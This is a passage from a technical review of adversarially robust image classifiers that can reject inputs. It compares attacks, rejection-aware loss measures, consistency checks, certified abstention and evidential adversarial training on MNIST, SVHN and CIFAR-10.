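In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found many of those missing errors. Their attack also looks for a confident wrong answer, but it runs a separate search for each wrong class, tries three step sizes, and keeps the result with the highest score. They retrained the networks with fading targets and compared this attack with Stutz and colleagues' main attack. The table gives the robust accuracy with detection, which is 100% minus Tramèr's robust error with detection, so rejecting an altered image does not count as an error.

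| Data | L-infinity limit | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold scored 50.0%, so the network with fading targets was now far behind. On handwritten digits, however, fading targets still scored 75.5% at a perturbation size of 0.4, which is beyond the limit used in training, while adversarial training with a threshold scored zero.

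Chen and colleagues tested only L-infinity changes, so they did not directly contradict the good results for L2, L1 and ten-pixel attacks. But those results came from the same family of searches, so the true robust errors may be a good deal higher than 52.2%, 58.8% and 23.0%.

### When rejecting an altered image has a cost

Chen and colleagues also objected to the measure. If it does not penalize rejecting altered images, a system can reject one that barely differs from the original and still get a perfect score. Their example is a self-driving car that cannot read a slightly altered speed-limit sign. A person may have to take over, although a better classifier would have read the sign correctly.

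They found that fading targets produce this behaviour. The digit classifier rejected only 1.8% of clean test digits, but an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of them by changing each pixel by at most 0.02. This is about five of 255 brightness steps and leaves the digits perfectly legible. The training targets make the result less surprising, because with a trained limit of 0.3, a change of 0.02 already lowers the target for the true class to 0.55.

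Chen and colleagues make the loss for rejecting an image depend on the size of its perturbation. Rejecting a clean image has a loss of 1, as does accepting an image and misclassifying it. The loss for rejecting a perturbed image never increases as the perturbation grows. In one version, this loss is 1 for perturbations up to a fraction α of the limit ε and 0 for larger ones. In another, it decreases gradually, for example as (1 − size/ε)².

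They summarise a system by a curve R(α), which is the share of images for which at least one of these is true:

- the system rejects or mislabels some version within αε
- the system accepts and mislabels some version within ε

At α = 0 this is the robust error with detection, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary robust error, with every rejection counted as a failure. A user with a step loss can read the total loss directly off the curve. For the ramp above, the total is

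2 ∫₀¹ R(α)(1 − α) dα

so failures caused by small changes have the most weight. If R is 0.4 up to α = 0.5 and 0.6 after that, the total is 0.45.

For the CIFAR-10 network with fading targets, R rose from 0.72 at α = 0 to 1.00 at α = 0.05. This extreme result is slightly artificial, because five percent of the limit is 0.4 of a brightness step, which would be rounded away if the image were saved in an ordinary file. The changes of 0.02 to the digits would survive rounding.

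### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues' method rejects an input if a small further perturbation would change its label. Laidlaw and Feizi had suggested such a check before, as had Tramèr. The method uses the same construction as the converse of Tramèr's theorem, but with a smaller distance.

Take any classifier that always answers, and reject every input within a distance c of its decision boundary. For two classes, Chen and colleagues prove that R(α) for this system is at most the classifier's ordinary robust error at distance

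max(αε + c, ε − c)

The first term covers rejections. If the system rejects a perturbed input within αε of the original, the boundary is at most c from that perturbed input, and therefore within αε + c of the original. The second term covers accepted errors and follows from the argument for Tramèr's converse.

When rejections carry no penalty and c is half of ε, the formula gives ε/2, which is Tramèr's factor of two. A smaller c gives less protection but leads to fewer rejections. If every image is at least ¾ε from the boundary and c is ¼ε, the system correctly labels every image perturbed by up to ½ε and never accepts an error within ε.

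An exact check is impractical for a deep network, so Chen and colleagues approximate it. Their system labels the input, then runs PGD for a few steps to look for a nearby image that the network labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. On CIFAR-10 they used ten PGD steps and a distance of 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness levels, chosen to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. The network can be trained with any kind of adversarial training.

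An attack on this kind of rejection has to find an altered image that the network mislabels and that keeps the same wrong label after the system's own search has tried to change it. Chen and colleagues raised the wrong class's score on both the altered image and the image the search produces from it. The search has no simple gradient, so they calculated the gradient as if the search left the image unchanged. They wrote similar attacks for each competing method, and counted a method as failing on an image if any attack succeeded.

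The next table gives the total loss on CIFAR-10. In the second and fourth columns, rejecting an altered image adds nothing to the loss. In the third, rejecting an image altered by up to 5% of the limit adds as much as an error.

| Method | 8/255, free | 8/255, small changes cost 1 | 16/255, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
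| Fading targets, confidence threshold | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Adversarial training, consistency check | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, consistency check | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

A confidence threshold added little to adversarial training, raising the network's robust accuracy from 47.6% without rejection to 50.0%. Using the consistency check instead raised it to 56.7%. The check also rejected fewer clean images than the threshold, 9.6% compared with 13.0%, although its error rate on the clean images it accepted was slightly higher. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, on 1,000 attacked images, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the check's advantage of nearly seven points over the threshold is probably real.

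All these figures come from a small network. The best classifiers on RobustBench reach 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 without rejecting any inputs, and Chen and colleagues did not test their check on a network that strong. Their best system failed on 78% of images when the perturbations were twice as large as those used in training.

On the digits, a network trained at 0.3 with a checking distance of 0.1 should be protected at 0.4, according to the formula, and its measured robust accuracy there was 90.4%. With a confidence threshold instead of the check, the same network's robust accuracy was zero. For the TRADES network, the check gave 86.7% at 0.4, slightly less than the 89.3% that network had at 0.3 without rejection. An exact check would have been at least as accurate at 0.4 as the original network was at 0.3, so either PGD missed some nearby changes of label or the test of the original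 network missed some errors.

The check also lets an attacker cause large numbers of rejections. At 0.3, the TRADES network on its own labelled 89.3% of attacked digits correctly. With the check, an attacker could get 99.6% of them rejected or mislabelled. Few would be mislabelled, but a person would have to read almost all of them. For this reason, the check did worse than a plain threshold on a ramp loss that falls slowly with distance. On CIFAR-10, where the checking distance is much smaller relative to the attack, adding the check reduced the share of attacked images labelled correctly by only about three percentage points.

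The check also takes more computation, since every input needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network.

### Learned scores, certificates and stored examples

In 2022, Pang and colleagues proposed learning a better confidence score during adversarial training. Like ConfidNet, their method tries to estimate the probability the network gives the true class. Among answers with a confidence above one half, this probability would separate right from wrong perfectly, because it exceeds one half exactly when the answer is right.

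To estimate the true-class probability, the network multiplies its confidence by an additional output between 0 and 1, which is trained to bring the product close to that probability. An attacker can raise this output along with the score of the wrong class. When Chen and colleagues attacked the product, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.8%, slightly below that of adversarial training with a plain threshold.

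In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues instead used a network with an extra class for abstaining and tried to prove that every version of an image within ε gets either the right label or the abstain class. They used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through the network. For example, if one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that subtracts the second from the first must output a value between 0.1 and 0.5. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the final outputs. If those limits rule out every wrong class, no attack within ε can succeed, even if the attacker knows the system.

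The ranges become looser from layer to layer, which makes certificates hard to get. The certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is well below what uncertified networks appear to achieve. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) tried several abstain classes instead of one, so that different kinds of altered image could go to different classes. Adding classes alone can make the model degenerate, so they added a term to the training loss that encourages the network to use all of them. They report a better balance between clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods.

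Chen and colleagues also tested the single abstain class, but trained it with PGD and without the interval bounds, so their result does not apply to the certified version. The total loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.533, worse than with a plain threshold. The loss did not change with the penalty for rejection, which suggests that the network hardly ever abstained under attack. The network never abstained on clean MNIST and SVHN images.

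Other systems reject an image if it produces hidden-layer activity far from that of stored training examples. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, reviewed eight detectors of this and related kinds, only three of which had been trained on adversarial images. Because comparing each input with many stored examples is slow, they replaced the comparison with small RBF networks, whose scores fall with distance from the data, and trained the reference points along with the rest of the detector. This made detection faster but not more robust. It reduced the number of reference points by a factor of up to 73 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, without lowering accuracy on clean or altered images.

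Work on combining several signals continues. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) argues for verification systems that examine several aspects of a model's behaviour instead of one confidence estimate.

### Better robust accuracy, worse ranking

Most research on adversarial training reports only how many attacked images a network labels correctly. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested whether adversarially trained networks also make good selective classifiers. They compared six existing training methods and one of their own under the same conditions, using two network designs, four ways of varying the training images, and three runs of each combination. Their main test was AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

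Higher robust accuracy did not reliably improve the ranking of errors. The table compares standard adversarial training with IKL-AT, a recent method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images. Both methods trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 with basic image variations. AUROC measures only the ranking, while AUGRC, for which lower is better, also reflects accuracy.

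| Measure | Adversarial training | IKL-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy, AutoAttack | 51.6% | 56.2% |
| AUROC, clean | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| AUROC, AutoAttack | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| AUGRC, clean | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AUGRC, AutoAttack | 12.3% | 11.3% |

IKL-AT was more accurate under attack, but it ranked its right answers above its wrong ones less reliably, with or without an attack. The gain in accuracy outweighed the poorer ranking on attacked images, but there was no such gain on clean images. Averaged over clean and attacked images and all four kinds of variation, IKL-AT had higher accuracy (69.9% compared with 68.1%) but a slightly worse AUGRC (8.0% compared with 7.9%).

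In practice, this means low coverage. With one kind of image variation, Sournac and colleagues measured what share of attacked images three strong methods could answer with at most 5% of the answers wrong. The share was 26% for a version of TRADES that also perturbs the weights during training, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for a version of TRADES with additional outputs for uncertainty. With a perfect ranking, the same networks could have answered between 53% and 58%.

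### Training on evidence

Sournac and colleagues' method, evidential adversarial training, replaces the softmax with an amount of evidence for each class, which is zero or more. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities. With ten classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of 0.1. If only "cat" has evidence, 8 units give it a probability of 0.5, and 90 units give it 0.91. The system rejects an image if the entropy of these probabilities is above a threshold.

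In technical terms, the evidence plus 1 gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. The training loss is

evidential loss on the clean image + 20 × D(log α, log α′)

where α′ belongs to the altered image and D measures the difference between the two. The first part rewards evidence for the true class and penalises evidence for the others. The second keeps the evidence stable under attack. The attacker in training does not look for a wrong label, but for the change within ε that alters the evidence most.

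Using logarithms limits changes in both the probabilities and the total evidence. If no value of log α moves by more than 0.1, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. The entropy then changes little, so only images near the threshold can switch between accepted and rejected. Training reduces the changes that its own attack finds, but it does not certify a limit on other changes.

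Averaged over the four kinds of variation on CIFAR-10, the evidential method had an accuracy of 71.8% over clean and attacked images, compared with 70.3% for the best existing method, and lowered AUGRC from 7.7% to 6.5%. It also did better than IKL-AT against L2 changes and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, though AUGRC under attack on Tiny-ImageNet fell only slightly, from 33.9% to 33.2%. It took a third less time to train than the best existing method.

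Without the stability term, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 1%. The special attacker seems less important. When Sournac and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary one that looks for wrong labels, AUGRC was slightly better, at 6.4% instead of 6.7%, and accuracy was almost the same.

### Tests that ignored the rejection rule

The evidential method trains against an attack on its evidence, but none of the attacks in the final tests targeted the rejection rule. Sournac and colleagues used AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, with 20 and 100 steps. These attacks are designed to cause wrong labels, but not to make the wrong answer confident enough for the system to accept it, or to get right answers rejected.

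AutoAttack causes more errors than PGD, but PGD can produce a worse AUGRC. IKL-AT labelled about four percentage points more images correctly under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Yet with one kind of image variation, its AUGRC was 14.1% under PGD and 12.1% under AutoAttack. For standard adversarial training, the figures were 15.5% and 12.2%. This is probably because AutoAttack normally returns the original image when it fails to change the label, so correct predictions keep their high confidence. PGD alters those images too, which lowers their confidence scores and brings them closer to those of the errors.

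The evidential method's lead also shrank in this test. Its AUGRC was 0.75 points lower than the best existing method's under AutoAttack, but 0.27 points lower under 100-step PGD with entropy as the rejection score for every method.

An attack on both the label and the entropy could therefore reduce the coverage of 18% to 26% further and shrink or remove the evidential method's advantage. Chen and colleagues' tests give some idea of how large this effect could be. On SVHN, their best system's robust accuracy was 71.1% against AutoAttack and 62.9% against the attack that also targeted its consistency check.
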